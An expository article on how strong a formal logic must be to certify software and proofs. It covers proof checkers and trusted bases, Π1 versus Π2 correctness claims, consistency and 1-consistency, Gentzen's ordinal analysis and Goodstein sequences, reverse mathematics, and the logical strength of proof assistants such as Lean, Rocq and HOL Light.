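# How strong a logic is needed to certify software and machine-checked proofs

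## What does a formal certificate establish?

Formal verification means proving that a program, a circuit or a mathematical theorem is correct, in enough detail that a computer can check every step. People write such proofs with a proof assistant, a program such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle or HOL Light, which helps them build a proof and then checks it. A successful check yields a certificate, a text that anyone with a suitable program can check again. Every certificate depends on a set of logical rules, and some sets of rules prove more than others. In many cases, logicians can determine exactly how strong the rules must be for a given claim and how much a user takes on trust in accepting them.

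### A small program and its proof

The following program takes a natural number n (0, 1, 2 and so on) and returns its square root, rounded down.

```
r = 0
while (r+1)*(r+1) <= n:
    r = r + 1
return r
```

On input 10, the variable r rises to 3, the loop stops because 4 × 4 exceeds 10, and the program returns 3. The correctness claim is that whenever the program returns r on input n, r² ≤ n < (r+1)². Tests can confirm this for finitely many inputs, and a proof covers the rest. At the start r is 0, so r² ≤ n. The loop raises r by one only if the new value still satisfies r² ≤ n, so by induction the inequality holds after any number of passes. The loop ends when r + 1 fails this test, so n < (r+1)².

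A human reader can accept that in a minute, but a computer needs a formal system: a language, axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a program to check whether a text is a proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* defines a formal system as one where an algorithm can decide whether a given statement is an axiom and whether a given step applies a rule correctly. A proof is a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a rule. The system for the square-root program needs the laws of addition and multiplication, a principle of induction, and a definition of the program's state after s steps.

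A proof checker is a program that accepts a text only if it is a proof in a given formal system. Checking a proof is routine compared with finding one, so a proof assistant can search with any heuristics as long as its kernel makes the final check. The kernel is the small, simple part of the proof assistant that users have to trust.

There are two common ways to arrange this. Under the de Bruijn criterion, the proof assistant writes out a complete low-level proof, and a separate, much simpler program checks it. Paulson (2022) explains in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* that someone who distrusts the proof can write the checker themselves, and then has to trust only their own work and the logical calculus. But complete proofs fill up memory, which was already a problem on the machines of 1972. The LCF architecture avoids storing proofs by checking each step as it happens.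 It does this by making theorems a special data type that only the kernel can create. HOL Light works this way, and its kernel is about 400 lines of code, according to Harrison's *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*.

A certificate means what people take it to mean only if everything in its trusted base works correctly. The trusted base includes the kernel, the compiler that translated it, the operating system, the processor and the code that displays formulas on the screen. Pollack (1997) points out in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* that the user reads a string of characters while the checker works on an internal data structure. If the two don't correspond, even a flawless kernel can't ensure that the user is reading what was checked. Adam Mickiewicz University's course notes, *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, describe the engineering aim as "not to abolish trust, but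 to concentrate it" where people can inspect it. Earlier systems fell far short of this. Pollack reports a remark by J Moore, who helped write the prover NQTHM, that for years anyone who wanted to believe everything it had checked would have done better to read all the proofs, because the prover's code was longer than the proofs.

### Four conditions

A certificate for a piece of software therefore establishes a conditional. The running system behaves as its users wanted, if:

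1. the logic is sound, meaning that the theorems of the formal system, at least those of the kind in question, are true;
2. the checker implements the logic, so that it accepts only texts that really are proofs in that formal system;
3. the formal statement expresses what its author meant;
4. the formal model matches the running system.

For a theorem of pure mathematics the fourth condition falls away, except that the checker itself still has to run on a physical machine.

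The square-root program shows how each condition can fail. Condition 1 fails if the formal system is inconsistent, meaning that it proves some statement and its negation. By elementary logic, such a system proves every statement, so it proves both that the program is correct and that it isn't. Condition 2 fails if the kernel has a soundness bug, which lets it accept something its formal system does not prove. Harrison mentions old versions of HOL that mishandled the renaming of variables.

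Condition 3 is the only one that a machine cannot settle. If the specification were only r² ≤ n, a program that returns 0 on every input would receive a valid certificate. Pollack separates the question of whether a text is a proof, which a machine can check, from the question of what it proves, which requires a person who understands the formal language. Once a trusted checker has accepted the proof, that person needs to read only the final statement, any outstanding assumptions, and the definitions on which the statement rests, and can skip the thousands of lemmas in between.

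As for condition 4, the proof above treats r and n as natural numbers with no upper limit. Many real machines use 32-bit integers, which run from 0 to 4,294,967,295 and then wrap round to 0. If n is the largest of these, the program never stops, because the loop continues as long as (r+1)² is at most n, and every number on such a machine is at most n. The proof is still correct, but it applies to a machine with unbounded integers. Pollack thinks that some gap between the model and the real machine will always remain, since any verified stack of software and hardware rests on a model of physical behaviour that only experiment can support.

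Logical strength bears directly on condition 1, and what condition 1 demands depends on the form of the claim.

### Safety claims and termination claims

Logicians sort statements about numbers by their quantifiers, the phrases "for every" and "there is". Most of what people want to know about programs falls into two of the resulting classes.

A Π1 statement is a claim that a computable test succeeds for every number. For example, "this program never reaches an error state" means that for every s, the program is not in an error state after s steps, and a computer can check any particular s by running the program for s steps. The correctness claim for the square-root program is also Π1. It states that for every n and s, if the program returns some r within s steps on input n, then r² ≤ n < (r+1)². This claim involves two numbers, n and s, but a standard coding combines each pair into a single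 number. The claim does not require the program ever to return anything.

Many famous conjectures have this form too. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and a program can check this for any given even number. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) gives an explicit machine that halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture has a counterexample, and another that does the same for the Riemann hypothesis. Every Π1 claim is equivalent to the claim that a certain program runs forever, because the program can test the numbers one after another and stop at the first failure.

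A Π2 statement has the form "for every input, some number passes a computable test." The standard example is "this program halts on every input", which means that for every n there is an s such that the program on input n has stopped after s steps. "Every request eventually gets a reply" has the same form. So does the twin prime conjecture, which Bresolin and Mamino formalize in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* as the statement that for every a there is a b such that no two numbers greater than 1 multiply to a+b or to a+b+2. Checking a given a and b is a computable test because the search for factors can stop at a+b+2.

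A termination claim often comes with a time limit, which changes it from a Π2 statement to a Π1 statement. For example, the square-root program stops on every input n after at most n passes through its loop. This is a Π1 statement, because for each n one can run the program for n passes and check whether it has stopped. A termination claim is irreducibly Π2 only when no one can compute a bound in advance.

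### When consistency is enough

Soundness is a strong requirement because everything the formal system proves must be true. Consistency requires only that the system never prove a contradiction. A short argument shows that consistency is enough to ensure that the Π1 statements the system proves are true.

If a formal system T is consistent and contains elementary arithmetic, every Π1 statement it proves is true. A Π1 statement has the form "for every n, P(n)", where P is a computable test. Suppose T proves such a statement and the statement is false. Then the test fails for some number, say 417. Running the test on 417 is a finite calculation, and T contains enough arithmetic to reproduce it line by line as a proof of "not P(417)". But T also proves P(417), as a special case of the general statement, so T is inconsistent.

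A counterexample to the square-root program's correctness would be an input and a finite run that ends in a wrong answer. The record of that run can be converted into a formal refutation, so a system that also proved the program correct would be inconsistent. Conversely, an inconsistent system proves everything, including false statements such as 0 = 1. Soundness and consistency are therefore equivalent for Π1 statements.

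Lecture notes from the University of Birmingham trace the argument to David Hilbert, who in the 1920s wanted to justify abstract mathematics to its critics. Hilbert divided mathematics into "real" statements, which were roughly the Π1 ones, and an "ideal" remainder, which included infinite sets and other objects nobody could inspect. If someone could show that the ideal part was consistent, its real consequences would have to be true, whether or not infinite sets exist. A user of a proof assistant can reason the same way. If a proof that a program never reaches an error state relies on axioms about enormous infinite sets, the user can accept the result without believing in those sets, as long as the axioms are consistent.

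The argument fails for Π2 statements. If a program runs forever on some input, no finite calculation exhibits that failure. A consistent system might therefore prove the false statement that the program halts on every input, and no computation would contradict it.

### The program that searches for a contradiction

Some consistent systems do exactly this, if the usual foundation of mathematics, Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice (ZFC), is consistent. A program can generate every finite text in turn, check whether it is a ZFC proof of 0 = 1, and halt if it finds one. This program halts if and only if ZFC is inconsistent. The arithmetical sentence Con(ZFC) expresses the consistency of ZFC. It is a Π1 statement, since it has the general form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program* gives for any consistency claim: for every sequence of formulas, that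 sequence is not a derivation of a contradiction.

By Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent formal system containing a modest amount of arithmetic can prove its own consistency. So if ZFC is consistent, it does not prove Con(ZFC), the statement that ZFC is consistent. Adding the negation of this statement to ZFC as an axiom gives the system ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC). If this system led to a contradiction, ZFC would prove Con(ZFC). Hence if ZFC is consistent, so is ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC).

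Yet this consistent system proves, in about one line from its extra axiom, that the contradiction-searching program halts, when in fact it does not. An engineer who received that termination proof could find that the checker has no bug, that the formal statement is accurate, and that the machine running the program matches the model perfectly. The certificate would be false even though conditions 2, 3 and 4 all held.

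The system is consistent even though it proves that the program halts at some step, when in fact the program runs forever. For each particular number s, the system can also prove that the program has not halted by step s, by reproducing the run. These statements contradict the claim that the program halts only when all infinitely many of them are taken together, and a proof can use only finitely many. Every structure that satisfies all the system's axioms contains extra "numbers" beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the program halts at one of those.

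A Π2 certificate requires the system to be 1-consistent, meaning that it proves no false statement of the form "there is a number that passes this computable test". Suppose such a system proves that a program halts on every input. Then for each particular input, it also proves that there is a step at which the program has halted. That statement has the form above, so it is true. Since this holds for every input, the program does halt on every input. ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC) is not 1-consistent, but it is consistent, and its Π1 theorems are all true.

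Two systems are equiconsistent if each is consistent whenever the other is. ZFC and ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC) are equiconsistent, but Bresolin and Mamino observe that a proof in the second "would hardly be persuasive". Nobody proposes to verify software in ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC), but the example affects how one should read consistency results about real proof assistants. Bresolin and Mamino imagine a mathematician who trusts a strong form of set theory, knows that Lean is equiconsistent with it, and receives a Lean proof of the twin prime conjecture. Equiconsistency alone gives this mathematician no reason to accept the conjecture, because the conjecture is Π2. Bresolin and Mamino supply the reason by proving a closer match between what the two systems prove. Pollack, whose running example was Fermat's last theorem, asked only for a logic that the reader believes consistent. That was enough for his example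 because the theorem is Π1, as it claims that a certain equation fails for every choice of whole numbers.

The contradiction-searching program also exists as an explicit, surprisingly small machine. Enthusiasts measure its size in the states of a Turing machine, the simplest standard model of a computer, where a state corresponds very roughly to a line of code. *Logical independence*, a page on the volunteer-maintained BusyBeaverWiki, lists the history of machines whose behaviour set theory cannot settle, from Yedidia and Aaronson's 7,910-state machine in May 2016 to a 215-state machine on 21 October 2026. Some entries are self-reported, but the 215-state machine comes with a proof file for Rocq. The claim for the first machine is less secure, because the machine tests a statement by the logician Harvey Friedman whose independence from set theory has no published proof.

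Andrew Wade's 432-state machine, from August 2025, saves space by searching for contradictions in a weakened set theory without the axioms of regularity and choice. According to notes on a University of Maryland page, searching the weaker theory is enough because any contradiction in ZFC translates into one there. The notes add that the machine does its job "assuming it has no bugs", which is condition 2.

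### The systems in order of strength

Hilbert had hoped to prove the consistency of strong systems inside weak and uncontroversial ones. By Gödel's theorem, such a weak system cannot prove even its own consistency, so it cannot prove the consistency of a stronger system that contains it. A consistency proof has to come from a system that goes beyond the one in question, and proving that system consistent requires going further still. This produces a ladder of systems, whose six main reference points are listed below, weakest first.

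- Primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA) covers functions that a program can compute with loops whose length it fixes in advance, and allows induction only for statements without quantifiers. Logicians often treat it as the uncontroversial background for studying other systems.
- Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard theory of the natural numbers, allows induction for every statement in the language of arithmetic.
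- Second-order arithmetic adds sets of natural numbers, one for each property that its language can express, and more than suffices for ordinary analysis and algebra.
- Higher-order logic (HOL) adds sets of sets, functions on functions and so on through every finite level, with an axiom of infinity and an axiom of choice. It is the logic of HOL Light and HOL4 and, with extensions, of Isabelle/HOL.
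- ZFC allows sets of far greater size and more than suffices for all ordinary mathematics.
- ZFC∞ is ZFC plus, for each number n, the axiom that there are n inaccessible cardinals. An inaccessible cardinal is an infinite size so large that the sets below it form a model of ZFC, and ZFC, if consistent, cannot prove that one exists. Any single proof in ZFC∞ uses only finitely many of the new axioms, which makes the system weaker than ZFC with the single axiom that there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals.

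From PA onwards, each system proves the consistency of the one before it. Each therefore proves at least one Π1 statement that its predecessor cannot prove, which is that an ordinary program searching for contradictions in the predecessor will never halt.

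## How is the strength of a formal system measured?

The ladder from PRA to ZFC∞ ranks one formal system above another if it can prove the other's consistency. Logicians also measure a system by the longest orderings it can prove to be well-ordered, by the programs it can prove to halt on every input, and by the theorems of ordinary mathematics that require its axioms. These measures mostly give the same ranking for the systems people use, but they differ in some simple cases.

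### Consistency strength and interpretability

A system S is at least as strong as T in consistency strength if a weak base theory, usually primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA), proves that if S is consistent, then so is T. The definition needs a base theory because, when both systems are in fact consistent, the consistency of each trivially implies the consistency of the other. The comparison therefore depends on which of these implications the base theory can prove.

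Peano arithmetic (PA), for instance, is strictly stronger than primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA). PA proves Con(PRA), the statement that PRA is consistent. If PRA proved that Con(PRA) implies Con(PA), then PA would also prove this implication, because it contains PRA, and would therefore prove Con(PA). By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that is impossible unless PA is inconsistent.

The usual way to show that one system is at least as strong as another is to interpret the weaker in the stronger. An interpretation of T in S is a translation from the language of T to the language of S that keeps the logical structure of statements and turns every axiom of T into a theorem of S. To interpret PA in ZFC, one translates 0 as the empty set and n + 1 as the set whose members are n and all the members of n, so 3 becomes {0, 1, 2}. "Every number has a successor" then becomes a statement about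 sets, which ZFC proves. A PA proof of 0 = 1 would translate line by line into a ZFC proof that the empty set has a member. Because the translation rewrites text mechanically, PRA can prove that it works.

A looser kind of translation connects PA with Heyting arithmetic (HA), which has the same axioms but drops the law of excluded middle, the rule that every statement is either true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof Theory* (2018) recounts that Gödel and Gerhard Gentzen found this translation independently in the early 1930s. It replaces "A or B" with "not both not-A and not-B", and "some x has the property" with "not every x lacks the property". Whenever PA proves a statement, HA proves its translation. The statement 0 = 1 contains neither phrase, so it translates to itself, and if PA proved it, HA would too. The two systems are therefore equiconsistent.

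### Ordinals up to ε0

Consistency strength only ranks systems relative to each other, but ordinals can give a single system a value. An ordinal is the length of a well-ordering, which is an ordering where every descending sequence is finite.

The finite ordinals are 0, 1, 2 and so on. The natural numbers in their usual order have length ω, the first infinite ordinal. Moving 0 to the end gives the order 1, 2, 3, …, 0, which has length ω + 1 because one item comes after an infinite run. Adding an item at the front gives another run of length ω, so 1 + ω = ω. All the even numbers followed by all the odd numbers have length ω + ω, or ω·2. An infinite series of such runs has length ω², and the same process continues through ω³ to ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and ever higher towers. The ordinal ε0 is the first one above all these towers, and the smallest ordinal α for which ω^α = α.

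Georg Cantor showed in 1897 that every ordinal above 0 is a sum of powers of ω in a unique way, with the exponents never increasing from left to right. Below ε0, the exponents are smaller ordinals that one can write in the same way, so each ordinal below ε0 has a finite name, such as ω^(ω+1) + ω²·5 + 3. To order two names, a program compares the leading terms first and moves right if they match, much as one compares two decimals. PRA deals only with natural numbers, but it can handle these infinite ordinals by working with their names.

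Descending sequences of these ordinals always end, but it may be impossible to bound their length in advance. From ω, the next step down goes to a finite number. If that number is a million, at most a million steps remain. From ω·2, the next step goes to some ω + n or lower. After at most n more steps, the sequence reaches ω or drops below it, and the previous case applies. Similar reasoning works for ω², then ω^ω, and so on up the towers.

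Transfinite induction is a method of proof that relies on the fact that every descending sequence of ordinals ends. To prove that every ordinal below ε0 has a property, it is enough to show that an ordinal has it whenever all smaller ordinals do. If some ordinal lacked the property, a smaller one would lack it too, then a still smaller one, and the sequence would never end, which is impossible.

### Gentzen's proof that PA is consistent

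Gentzen published a consistency proof for PA in 1936 and a revised version in 1938. The revised proof runs as follows.

1. Suppose that someone has a PA proof of a contradiction.
2. Compute from the text of that proof an ordinal below ε0.
3. Apply a fixed procedure that rewrites the text as another PA proof of a contradiction, with a smaller ordinal.
4. Repeat the procedure forever, which produces an infinite descending sequence of ordinals below ε0.
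5. No such sequence exists, so nobody can have a PA proof of a contradiction.

The ordinal assignment, the rewriting procedure and the comparison of ordinals are all primitive recursive, the kind of computation PRA covers, so PRA can verify everything except step 5. That step requires one extra principle, transfinite induction up to ε0 for primitive recursive properties. Rathjen (2006), in *The art of ordinal analysis*, emphasizes that the induction is restricted to these properties and adds that a base theory even weaker than PRA is enough for the rest.

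PRA with this extra principle proves Con(PA), which PA cannot prove, but it does not prove all of PA's ordinary induction, which covers statements with any number of quantifiers. So neither system proves everything the other does. Someone who doubts PA will find Gentzen's proof convincing only if step 5 seems more evident to them than PA's own axioms. The logician Gaisi Takeuti thought that one could come to see the truth of step 5 through thought experiments on descending sequences, like the argument above for ω and ω·2.

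A later version by Kurt Schütte makes it clearer where ε0 comes from. It replaces induction with a rule under which F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on together imply that F(n) holds for every n. Because this rule has infinitely many premises, proofs become infinite trees, whose heights are ordinals. Deriving F(n) from F(0) takes about n applications of the induction step, so a tree with a branch for every n has height about ω. A whole PA proof becomes a tree of height ω + m for some finite m.

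The next stage removes cuts, which are lemmas that a proof establishes, uses, and then drops from its conclusion. Without cuts, every formula in a proof is part of the conclusion, so the proof cannot end in 0 = 1. Removing the most complex cuts from a tree of height α can raise its height to ω^α. Since any given PA proof uses lemmas of limited complexity, finitely many rounds remove them all. The resulting height is a finite tower of ω's, which is always below ε0, although no smaller ordinal bounds the towers for all PA proofs.

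Gentzen also showed that ε0 is the best possible value. PA proves transfinite induction up to every ordinal below ε0, but it cannot do so for ε0 itself, because it could then carry out all five steps and prove its own consistency. More generally, the proof-theoretic ordinal of a system is the smallest ordinal that is at least as long as every computable well-ordering that the system can prove to be well-ordered. For PA it is ε0, although strictly one must first add a symbol for an arbitrary set to PA, since well-ordering is a claim about all sets of numbers.

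### Goodstein sequences

Ordinals below ε0 can also be used to answer a question about natural numbers that PA cannot settle. In 1944, Reuben Goodstein studied sequences that can start from any natural number. The first step writes the number in base 2, with the exponents also in base 2, so that 8 is 2^(2+1), then replaces every 2 with 3 and subtracts 1. The second step writes the result in base 3 in the same way, replaces every 3 with 4, and subtracts 1. The base keeps increasing by 1 at each step until the sequence reaches 0.

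The sequence starts at 3, which is 2 + 1 in base 2. The first step replaces the 2 with 3 and subtracts 1, which gives 3 + 1 − 1 = 3. The second step replaces this 3 with 4 and subtracts 1, which gives 3 again. In base 4 the number 3 is a single digit, so raising the base no longer changes it, and the sequence counts down to 0. The last column shows the ordinal obtained by replacing the base with ω.

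| Base | Value | Written in that base | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 + 1 | ω + 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | ω |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The values stay level at first, but the ordinals fall at every step. Raising the base doesn't change the ordinal, because ω replaces the base, whatever it is. Subtracting 1 then lowers the ordinal. The same holds for every starting number, so every Goodstein sequence produces a descending sequence of ordinals below ε0 and must end.

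The sequence from 4 is much longer. It begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83, 109, and the corresponding ordinals begin with ω^ω and ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2. It reaches 0 after 3·2^402,653,211 − 2 terms, a number with more than 121 million digits.

In 1982, Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris proved that PA, if consistent, cannot prove that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0. PA does prove it for each particular starting number, because each run is a finite calculation. But within PA, the general statement implies Con(PA), so a proof of it would contradict Gödel's theorem. Unlike Con(PA), Goodstein's theorem doesn't mention proofs or formal systems. It is a Π2 statement, equivalent to the claim that a short program halts on every input if it computes the terms and stops at 0.

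### Functions that a system can prove total

A computable function is provably total in a system if, for at least one program that computes it, the system proves that the program halts on every input. The system may not be able to prove this for every program that computes the function. For example, one program checks whether its input encodes a ZFC proof of 0 = 1, loops forever if it does, and returns 0 otherwise. If ZFC is consistent, this program always returns 0, but ZFC cannot prove that it always halts. The function is still provably total in ZFC, since a program that just returns 0 also computes it.

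One can compare systems on this measure by how fast their provably total functions grow. A standard scale starts with F₀(n) = n + 1 and defines Fₖ₊₁(n) as the result of starting with n and applying Fₖ n times. This gives F₁(n) = 2n and F₂(n) = n·2ⁿ, and F₃ grows faster than a tower of n twos. The function at the ordinal ω is the diagonal, F_ω(n) = Fₙ(n), and the scale continues through the larger ordinals by iteration and diagonalization.

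The provably total functions of PRA are the primitive recursive functions, and each of them eventually stays below some F_k with k finite. PRA therefore can't prove F_ω total, but PA can. Georg Kreisel and Stanley Wainer showed that the provably total functions of PA are those that a program can compute within a number of steps bounded by some F_α with α below ε0. The function that gives the length of the Goodstein sequence from n eventually outgrows all of these, which is another way to see the Kirby–Paris theorem. The sequence from 4 has length exactly F_ω(3) − 2.

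For every 1-consistent formal system, there is a total computable function that the system cannot prove total. A program can search the system's proofs and list the programs that the system proves halt on every input. Let D(n) be 1 plus the output of the n-th listed program on input n. Because the system is 1-consistent, the listed programs do halt on every input, so D is total and computable. But for every n, D differs from the n-th listed function at n, so the system cannot prove D total.

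### Reverse mathematics

Unlike the previous measures, which compare systems with each other, reverse mathematics starts from a known theorem and looks for the axioms it requires. Harvey Friedman and Stephen Simpson developed the programme within second-order arithmetic, where sets of natural numbers can encode real numbers, continuous functions and countable algebraic structures.

The method relies on a weak base system called RCA0, which has restricted induction and guarantees little more than the existence of computable sets. A logician first proves the theorem from RCA0 plus some axiom about which sets exist, then uses RCA0 and the theorem to derive that axiom. The second step is called a reversal. If both steps succeed, no weaker axiom added to RCA0 can prove the theorem.

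The theorem that every bounded increasing sequence of real numbers has a limit implies that some real number encodes which programs halt. Suppose all programs are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and let xₙ be the sum of 1/2^(i+1) over every program i up to n that has halted within n steps. This sequence never decreases and never exceeds 1, and a computer can produce each term. Suppose it has a limit x. To find out whether program i halts, one can compute terms until n is at least i and x − xₙ is less than 1/2^(i+1). If program i hasn't halted within n steps, it never will, since halting later would add 1/2^(i+1) to the sum and push it past x.

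So the limit encodes the answer to every halting question, which no program can compute. RCA0 cannot prove the theorem, because its axioms all hold even when only computable sets exist. Extending the argument shows that the theorem is equivalent over RCA0 to arithmetical comprehension, the axiom that every property stated with quantifiers over numbers alone defines a set. Adding this axiom to RCA0 gives the system ACA0.

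A large share of ordinary theorems are either provable in RCA0 or equivalent to the main axiom of one of four stronger systems. The table below lists all five systems, with PRA and PA for comparison. The ordinals for the five come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

| System | Main axiom | Example theorem | Proof-theoretic ordinal |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRA | Induction without quantifiers | | ω^ω |
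| RCA0 | Computable sets exist | Intermediate value theorem | ω^ω |
| WKL0 | Every infinite binary tree has an infinite branch | Heine–Borel covering theorem | ω^ω |
| PA | Induction for all arithmetical statements | | ε0 |
| ACA0 | Arithmetical properties define sets | Bounded increasing sequences converge | ε0 |
| ATR0 | Arithmetical definitions can continue along any well-ordering | Ulm's theorem on countable abelian groups | Γ0 |
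| Π11-CA0 | Properties with one "for every set" define sets | Cantor–Bendixson theorem on closed sets | ψ(Ω_ω) |

PRA cannot express that an ordering is well-ordered, so the definition above does not apply to it directly. Logicians assign PRA the ordinal ω^ω because it has the same provably total functions as RCA0.

### Beyond ε0

The last two ordinals in the table need new notation, some of which Oswald Veblen supplied in 1908. The solutions of ω^α = α are ε0, ε1, ε2 and so on, and the function that lists them has fixed points of its own. Another function lists those fixed points, and one can repeat this step any finite or infinite number of times. Γ0 is the first ordinal above 0 that this process cannot reach from smaller ordinals. In the 1960s, Solomon Feferman and Schütte independently identified it as the limit of predicative mathematics, which avoids defining a set by reference to a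 collection that contains it.

Π11-CA0 breaks this restriction, since it defines sets of numbers by conditions that refer to all sets of numbers. Logicians name its ordinal using a method that Heinz Bachmann introduced in 1950. They treat very large ordinals Ω₁, Ω₂ and so on as labels, and a collapsing function ψ turns expressions containing those labels into names for much smaller, countable ordinals. A program can still compare these names. Takeuti gave the first ordinal analysis of a system at this level in 1967.

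Full second-order arithmetic is much harder to analyze. Logicians have had other kinds of consistency proofs for it since the 1960s, but these use the same set-existence axioms whose consistency is in question, or stronger ones. An ordinal analysis would replace those axioms with a claim about one explicit ordering. According to the February 2024 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has yet produced one.

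Three months earlier, however, *An ordinal analysis of ΠN-Collection* (Arai, 2023) had claimed the result. The preprint divides second-order arithmetic into an infinite series of fragments and translates each into a set theory. For each fragment, it argues that a certain ordinal is an upper bound on the fragment's ordinal, and that the fragment proves every smaller ordinal in the notation to be well-ordered. Any proof in second-order arithmetic uses only one fragment, so the ordinal of the whole system is the limit of the fragments' ordinals, which Arai writes as ψ_Ω(I_ω). Part of the argument extends an earlier paper that had not yet appeared.

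Towsner (2024) used an independent approach in *Proofs that Modify Proofs*. The main idea is to represent a function that transforms proofs as another proof tree, so that the method can handle functions on functions. Towsner describes the March 2024 draft as work in progress. It includes an argument that suitable ordinal bounds exist but does not calculate them, and some of the proofs are only sketched. Towsner refers to Arai's analysis as "recently announced" and does not check it. Arai's value is therefore best read as a detailed claim by a leading specialist, and the table stops at Π11-CA0.

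### Where the measures disagree

Adding Con(PA) to PA as an axiom gives a system of greater consistency strength, since it proves PA consistent, but its proof-theoretic ordinal is still ε0. *The behavior of higher proof theory I* (2024) credits Kreisel with the more general result that adding true statements about numbers never changes the ordinal, and neither does adding true statements that some set of numbers has a given arithmetical property.

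Among Schütte's infinite trees, every true arithmetical statement has a proof of finite height, because the infinite rule can go through all the cases. If such a statement is added to PA as an axiom, one can attach its tree wherever a proof uses the axiom and then remove the cuts as before, and the final height is still below ε0. A cut-free proof that an ordering is well-ordered must be roughly as tall as the ordering is long, so the new axiom cannot help PA prove that an ordering of length ε0 is well-ordered.

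Systems with the same ordinal can differ enormously in consistency strength. *Automatic structures and the problem of natural well-orderings* (2024) gives the example of PA + Con(ZF), where ZF is ZFC without the axiom of choice. This system has the same ordinal as PA, ε0, but greater consistency strength than ZF. If PA + Con(ZF) is consistent, then Con(ZF) is true, because it is a Π1 statement and a consistent extension of PA proves only true Π1 statements. PRA cannot prove the converse, because PA + Con(ZF) would then prove its own consistency.

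Adding Con(PA) does not produce new provably total functions either. If PA + Con(PA) proves that a program halts on every input, then PA alone proves that a modified version halts on every input, where the modified version also searches for a contradiction in PA and stops if it finds one. This is because the original computation finishes if PA is consistent, and the search succeeds if it is not. Since PA is consistent, the search never succeeds, and the modified program computes the same function as the original. Adding Goodstein's theorem to PA instead also leaves the ordinal at ε0, by Kreisel's result, but it makes the length of a Goodstein sequence a provably total function.

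Some logicians use a finer ordinal that does reflect consistency statements. It is the number of times one must add a consistency statement to a weak arithmetic, continuing through the infinite ordinals, to prove all the Π1 theorems of a given system. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) gives ε0 for PA and ε0·2 for PA + Con(PA).

The finer measure depends on choosing a sensible notation for the ordinals, and *Π01 ordinal analysis beyond first order arithmetic* (2012) warns that artificial notations can give almost any answer. For example, arrange the natural numbers in their usual order until one of them encodes a contradiction in ZFC, then put that number and all later ones in reverse order. If ZFC is consistent, this is the usual order, of length ω. If ZFC is inconsistent, the reversed part descends forever, so the claim that the ordering is well-ordered implies Con(ZFC). With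 this notation, ZFC would look weaker than PRA.

Systems can also agree on several measures and still prove different theorems. RCA0 and WKL0 are equiconsistent and have the same ordinal and the same provably total functions, but only WKL0 proves the Heine–Borel theorem. PA and HA prove the same Π2 statements, but HA cannot prove that every program either halts or does not, which PA can. ZFC plus the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the number of real numbers, is equiconsistent with ZFC plus its negation. The two systems contradict each other about infinite sets but prove the same statements about natural numbers, and so the same correctness claims about programs.

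Consistency strength and interpretability can also rank theories differently. Von Neumann–Bernays–Gödel set theory (NBG) adds classes to ZFC but proves nothing new about sets, so the two are equiconsistent. Yet ZFC, if consistent, cannot interpret NBG. Because NBG needs only finitely many axioms, an interpretation would use only finitely many axioms of ZFC, and ZFC proves any finite set of its own axioms consistent. ZFC would then prove that NBG is consistent, and therefore that ZFC is too, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

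Despite these cases, the systems that mathematicians have proposed for their own sake line up in order of consistency strength, with no infinite descending chains. *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (Pakhomov and Walsh, 2018) offers an explanation based on a coarser ordering, in which one system ranks above another if it proves that the other's theorems of the form "for every set of numbers, …" are true. The paper proves that this ordering has no infinite descending sequences among extensions of ACA0 whose theorems of this form are true, so every such system has a rank. For systems slightly stronger than ACA0, the rank equals the proof-theoretic ordinal. Descending chains of artificial systems do exist in the ordinary consistency ordering, so the result leaves open what makes a system natural.

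Ordinal analysis has not reached systems nearly as strong as HOL or ZFC, so logicians compare the foundations of most proof assistants by consistency strength and by translating one into another.

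## How strong are the proof assistants in use?

The main proof assistants range in strength from slightly above PA to beyond ZFC∞. Metamath's main library and Mizar start from axioms of set theory, so they are as strong as those axioms. Most of the others use a type theory, in which every expression has a type, such as "natural number" or "function from numbers to numbers". To find the strength of a type theory, logicians translate between it and set theory in both directions.

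Werner's *Sets in Types, Types in Sets* (1997) did both for the calculus of inductive constructions (CIC), the type theory from which the logics of Rocq and Lean descend. Kirst and Smolka (2017) built on the first half of that work, and Amin Timany and Matthieu Sozeau's *Consistency of pCuIC* extended the second half to a newer version of Rocq's logic. The main work on Lean is Mario Carneiro's 2019 thesis, *The Type Theory of Lean*. Broekhoff's *Don't trust, verify* (2025) reproduces its abstract. Agda's logic grew out of Martin-Löf type theory, which second-order arithmetic can interpret, according to a remark by Carneiro in Olšák's forum thread *Can ZFC model restricted Lean?* (2025).

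| Proof assistant | Logic | Known strength | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL2 | Recursive functions on numbers and lists, with induction up to ε0 | Slightly above PA | Gentzen's argument |
| Agda | Martin-Löf type theory with further kinds of inductive definition | Core theory below second-order arithmetic; no exact value for the whole language | Carneiro, in Olšák's thread |
| HOL Light, HOL4 | HOL | Above second-order arithmetic, below ZFC | A model in set theory |
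| Isabelle/HOL | HOL with overloaded definitions | As for HOL Light | The same model; a translator into ZF |
| Metamath (main library) | ZFC, plus an optional axiom | ZFC, or as for Mizar with the optional axiom | Its axioms |
| Rocq | CIC | ZFC∞ with optional axioms, for idealized versions; only bounds without them | Werner; Kirst and Smolka; *Consistency of pCuIC* |
| Lean | CIC with three added axioms | ZFC∞ | Carneiro's thesis; Bresolin and Mamino |
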